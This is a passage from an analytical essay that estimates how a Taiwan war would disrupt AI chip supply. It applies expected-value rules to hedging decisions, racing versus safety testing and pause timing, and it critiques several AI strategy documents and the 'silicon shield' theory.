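Suppose that 60% of wars would start as blockades and 40% as invasions. Suppose also that a blockade would have a 60% chance of stopping most chip exports for a year, and an invasion a 90% chance. Given a war, the chance of losing most of a year's exports is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 72%, close to the 70% used in earlier examples. If the chance of war over five years is 10%, the chance of that loss is about 7%. Forecasts and base rates support the 10%. The game and the fuel figures partly support the 60% chance that a blockade stops exports, and the 90% for invasions is a guess.

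It is even less certain how much a lost year of chips would delay AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that AI chips typically last only a few years. Suppose each chip lasts four years and a company has doubled its purchases every year, so its four batches of chips are in the ratio 1:2:4:8. If deliveries stop, the company loses only the oldest batch in the first year, or 7% of its chips. It has lost 20% after two years and 47% after three.

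The company falls behind its plans at once, and after a year it has 93% of its original computing power instead of the planned 200%. That would put its computing power a little over a year behind schedule. The delay to its AI research could be shorter if it moved chips from serving customers to research, or longer if its next model needed a larger cluster than it had. Forecasting platforms could ask how much a war would delay AI research, but a useful forecast would have to be conditional on a war that will probably not happen.

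### When a hedge is worth its price

A hedge is anything a planner buys to reduce a possible loss. If it costs C and would avert a loss of A with probability p, it is worth buying when

p × A > C

Here p is the chance that the loss would happen without the hedge and that the hedge would work. For a yearly cost, p is the annual hazard times the chance that a war would stop chip deliveries, taken here as 70%. Annual hazards of 1%, 3% and 10% give p = 0.7%, 2.1% and 7%. The earlier estimates of the hazard for the coming year run from about 1% to 4%. A planner who took the April market prices at face value would use a hazard near 10%.

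The table applies the rule to an invented AI company that would lose $20 billion if no new chips arrived for a year.

| Hedge | Yearly cost | Loss averted | Value at 1% | Value at 3% | Value at 10% | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts to keep old servers running | $8m | $2bn | $14m | $42m | $140m | 0.6% |
| Design work and reserved capacity at a factory outside Taiwan | $50m | $10bn | $70m | $210m | $700m | 0.7% |
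| Paying extra to have all chips made and packaged abroad | $400m | $15bn | $105m | $315m | $1,050m | 3.8% |
| Three months' supply of chips in a warehouse | $1,500m | $5bn | $35m | $105m | $350m | 43% |

The spare parts and the reserved capacity are worth buying at all three hazards, so the company needn't wait for a better forecast of war. Moving all production abroad is worth the cost only if the hazard is above 3.8%. A reasonable planner could put the hazard above or below that threshold, so better evidence about the onset of war could change this decision.

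The warehouse isn't worthwhile at any hazard rate because chips lose value so quickly. The company would do better to install the chips as soon as they arrive, since they would then earn money as well as provide insurance. But every AI company wants to do this, and TSMC can't make enough chips for all of them. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that Wei said in early 2026 that the industry was short of chips, not power. Stockpiles make more sense for materials that don't go out of date, such as the helium and LNG that Taiwan's chip industry association has asked the government to stockpile (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, LNG*).

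The rule treats a dollar lost in a war like any other dollar. If the loss would bankrupt a company, the company should pay more than p × A, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss.

TSMC expects its foreign factories to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years. Its forecast for the last quarter of 2026 implies yearly revenue of about $213 billion, so moving production abroad costs around $7.5 billion a year. This estimate is rough, partly because new factories in Taiwan also start out expensive. To justify that cost as insurance alone, the foreign factories would have to avert a loss of about $1.1 trillion at a 1% hazard, $360 billion at 3%, or $110 billion at 10%. A quarter of TSMC's yearly revenue is only about $53 billion, but its customers would lose much more than the price of the missing chips. The factories also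 have other benefits, such as satisfying American customers and politicians.

Slow hedges may also arrive too late. If a factory is four years from production, the chance that it opens before a war is 96% when the annual risk of war is 1%, 89% at 3% and 66% at 10%. A higher risk makes protection more valuable, but it also favours protection that a company can have within months.

### Racing, pausing and "windows"

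The better choice can depend on how likely a war is and when it would come. Suppose a government can finish an advanced AI system in two years by cutting safety testing, or in four years with full testing, and a war would stop the project. Taking the two-year option raises the chance of finishing before a war by 2 percentage points if the annual chance of war is 1%, about 6 points if it is 3%, and 15 points if it is 10%. If skipping the tests adds 5 points of risk of a serious accident, and the government considers an accident as bad as not finishing, the faster option is a mistake at 1%, roughly neutral at 3% and attractive at 10%.

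That calculation assumes that racing doesn't affect the chance of war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it might, because Chinese leaders who expected an American breakthrough would have more reason to cut off the chips. Racing halves the time during which a war could interrupt the project, so it helps only if it less than doubles the hazard. If the hazard tripled, racing would lower the chance of finishing before a war at all three starting hazards, even without accidents.

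Timing an international pause in AI development involves the same uncertainty. Suppose negotiators have a 50% chance of agreement now, or 55% in two years, when methods for checking compliance should be better. If a war would end the talks, waiting gives them a 54% chance of agreement when the annual chance of war is 1%, 52% when it is 3%, and 45% when it is 10%. They should wait in the first two cases but not in the third.

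Plans that depend on a particular year are weaker still. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a "shrinking window of opportunity" for China before TSMC's foreign factories can meet more American demand, which they don't expect before 2030. They note that the Chinese military's 2027 readiness goal, a party congress that year and the 2028 elections in Taiwan and the United States all fall within this period. These are reasons to assign slightly more of the total risk to the next few years. But prediction market prices on conflicts have been much better at predicting whether an event would happen than when, and American agencies reported in March that China had no fixed timeline. A government that cut safety testing to finish by 2027 would be relying on the forecast's timing, which is its least reliable part.

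### Forecasts inside AI strategy documents

In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Hsiao doubts that American chip factories will be ready in time, partly because China is, in Hsiao's view, closing the gap in AI. Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, far more than TrendForce's figure of 28% of advanced capacity in 2030. Hsiao concludes that Washington should use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case, both at home and to Beijing, for the island's stability. This advice holds at almost any probability of war, because making the case takes little effort. If the decisive stage of the AI competition came in the late 2030s, however, the Arizona factories would matter a great deal and Hsiao's pessimism about them would be wrong.

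*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) forecasts that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage. It therefore recommends making more AI chips at home. The forecast is conditional on an invasion, so evidence about how likely an invasion is can't refute it. But the case for spending still depends on the probability of an invasion multiplied by the damage it would do. If that probability is low, expensive factories are justified only if losing the AI lead would be a very large loss, and the paper's position is that it would be.

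The other forecast is that rival states would threaten or sabotage an AI project that was about to give one of them dominance, and that this threat would deter such projects. The idea, known as "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", depends on how leaders would behave in a situation that has never arisen. If a government doubted that its rival would dare to sabotage a project, the deterrent would fail, so planners shouldn't rely on it in place of other protections.

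In AI 2027, Chinese leaders consider moving against Taiwan, but no war over the island interrupts the chip supply in either ending. Leaving out a war is reasonable for a single most likely story, because even at a 10% hazard, the chance of getting through 2027 without an invasion or blockade is 90%. A planner who uses the scenario's dates should still add some chance of a delay of a year or more, and that chance should be larger if the hazard is higher.

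In one story in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an American company develops an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the United States accepts monitoring to avoid it. No such system appeared by then, and the story is not evidence that China would make the threat. But the paper is mainly about how governments could check each other's AI development, which would be useful whatever led to an agreement, so its recommendations don't depend on the story being accurate.

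### Do the chips deter a war?

According to the "silicon shield" theory, Taiwan's chips protect it because both China and the United States would lose too much if the factories closed. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that this theory misidentifies what deters an invader, and that deterrence depends on whether trade relies on products that nobody can replace, such as ASML's machines. Large trade volumes did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Russia redirected its energy exports afterwards. China couldn't operate captured TSMC factories without machines, software and chemicals from several other countries, so it would gain little by seizing them.

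This is a good reason not to invade Taiwan for its chips, but a much weaker reason not to invade to deny them to someone else. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that American export controls have already cut China off from many of Taiwan's best chips, so China has less to lose than it once did. If its leaders thought the United States was about to win the AI race, the closure of Taiwan's factories might suit them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most. They also list reasons for restraint, including a fragile economy, doubts about the military's readiness, and a possible belief in Beijing that the talk of human-level AI is exaggerated.

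Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories, and treats this as a sign that China doesn't want Taiwan for its chips. That seems right, but the ban would also reduce what China would lose in a war. Such a ban is only slightly more likely if China is planning an attack than if it isn't, because a government worried about further American export controls would do the same.

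Chips probably have only a small effect on whether China attacks Taiwan, because Chinese leaders see that decision as mainly about territory and their own legacy. It is also unclear whether chips make an attack more or less likely, so planners should not lower their estimate of the risk because of the "silicon shield."

Moving chip production out of Taiwan could raise the risk of the war it is meant to insure against. If the United States needed Taiwan less, it might be less willing to fight for it, and the CSIS invasion game suggests that Taiwan's defense depends heavily on American help. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that China might act before the move is complete, while it could still do the most damage. In the longer run, they expect factories abroad to reduce what China would gain from cutting off supplies.

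In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) instead warns that TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like a bribe that draws the United States into a war, and argues that protecting factories in Taiwan can't justify American intervention. If Goldstein is right about its effect, the investment could make China more cautious by making American intervention more likely. But only people who would accept the risk of a war between nuclear powers would see that as a benefit.

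The increase in risk that would cancel the benefit depends on who is deciding. A company that halves its potential chip loss comes out ahead unless the move more than doubles the chance of war. A government also has to count deaths and everything else a war would destroy. If lost chips were a fifth of the total harm, halving them would reduce that harm by 10%, and an 11% rise in the annual chance of war, from 2.1% to about 2.3%, would cancel the gain. None of the sources on war is precise enough to detect such a small change.

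Taiwan is unlikely to suddenly lose the deterrence that its chip industry provides. TSMC has 13 factories under way or planned in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, so American companies will depend on the island for years. Governments that support moving production abroad could also strengthen Taiwan's defences and energy supply, which would help offset any loss of deterrence.

### Acting on a game's failure points

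The win counts in the CSIS games aren't probabilities, but a planner can act on the weakness that Cancian and Heginbotham found in Taiwan's energy supply, because fuel stocks and import figures confirm it independently of the game. A finding that depended on how Chinese commanders would react would need much more support before anyone spent money on it.

The hedge still has to be worth its cost at the low end of the range of estimates for the chance of war. Suppose larger fuel stocks and more domestic power would cut the chance that a blockade stops chip exports for a year from 60% to 40%. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of losing a year's chips in a war would fall from 72% to 60%. If that loss would cost the world $1 trillion, the improvement is worth about $5 billion over five years when the chance of war is 4%, $12 billion when it is 10%, and $23 billion when it is 19%. A $3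 billion programme would be worth its cost throughout the range.

Hedges differ in what they protect against as well as in price. Taiwan wants to buy more LNG from the United States, which supplied about 10% of its LNG in 2025. The goal for 2029 is 25% according to CSIS and 15–20% according to Simorre. More American gas would help if the Strait of Hormuz closed again, but tankers from Texas would have as much trouble getting through a Chinese blockade as tankers from Qatar. Larger fuel stocks on the island would help in both cases. So would restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant, because a reactor can run for more than a year on one load of fuel. Taiwan's state power company applied to renew the plant's licence in March 2026. Industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take several months to a year and a half, much less time than TSMC needs to build a new factory and bring it into production.
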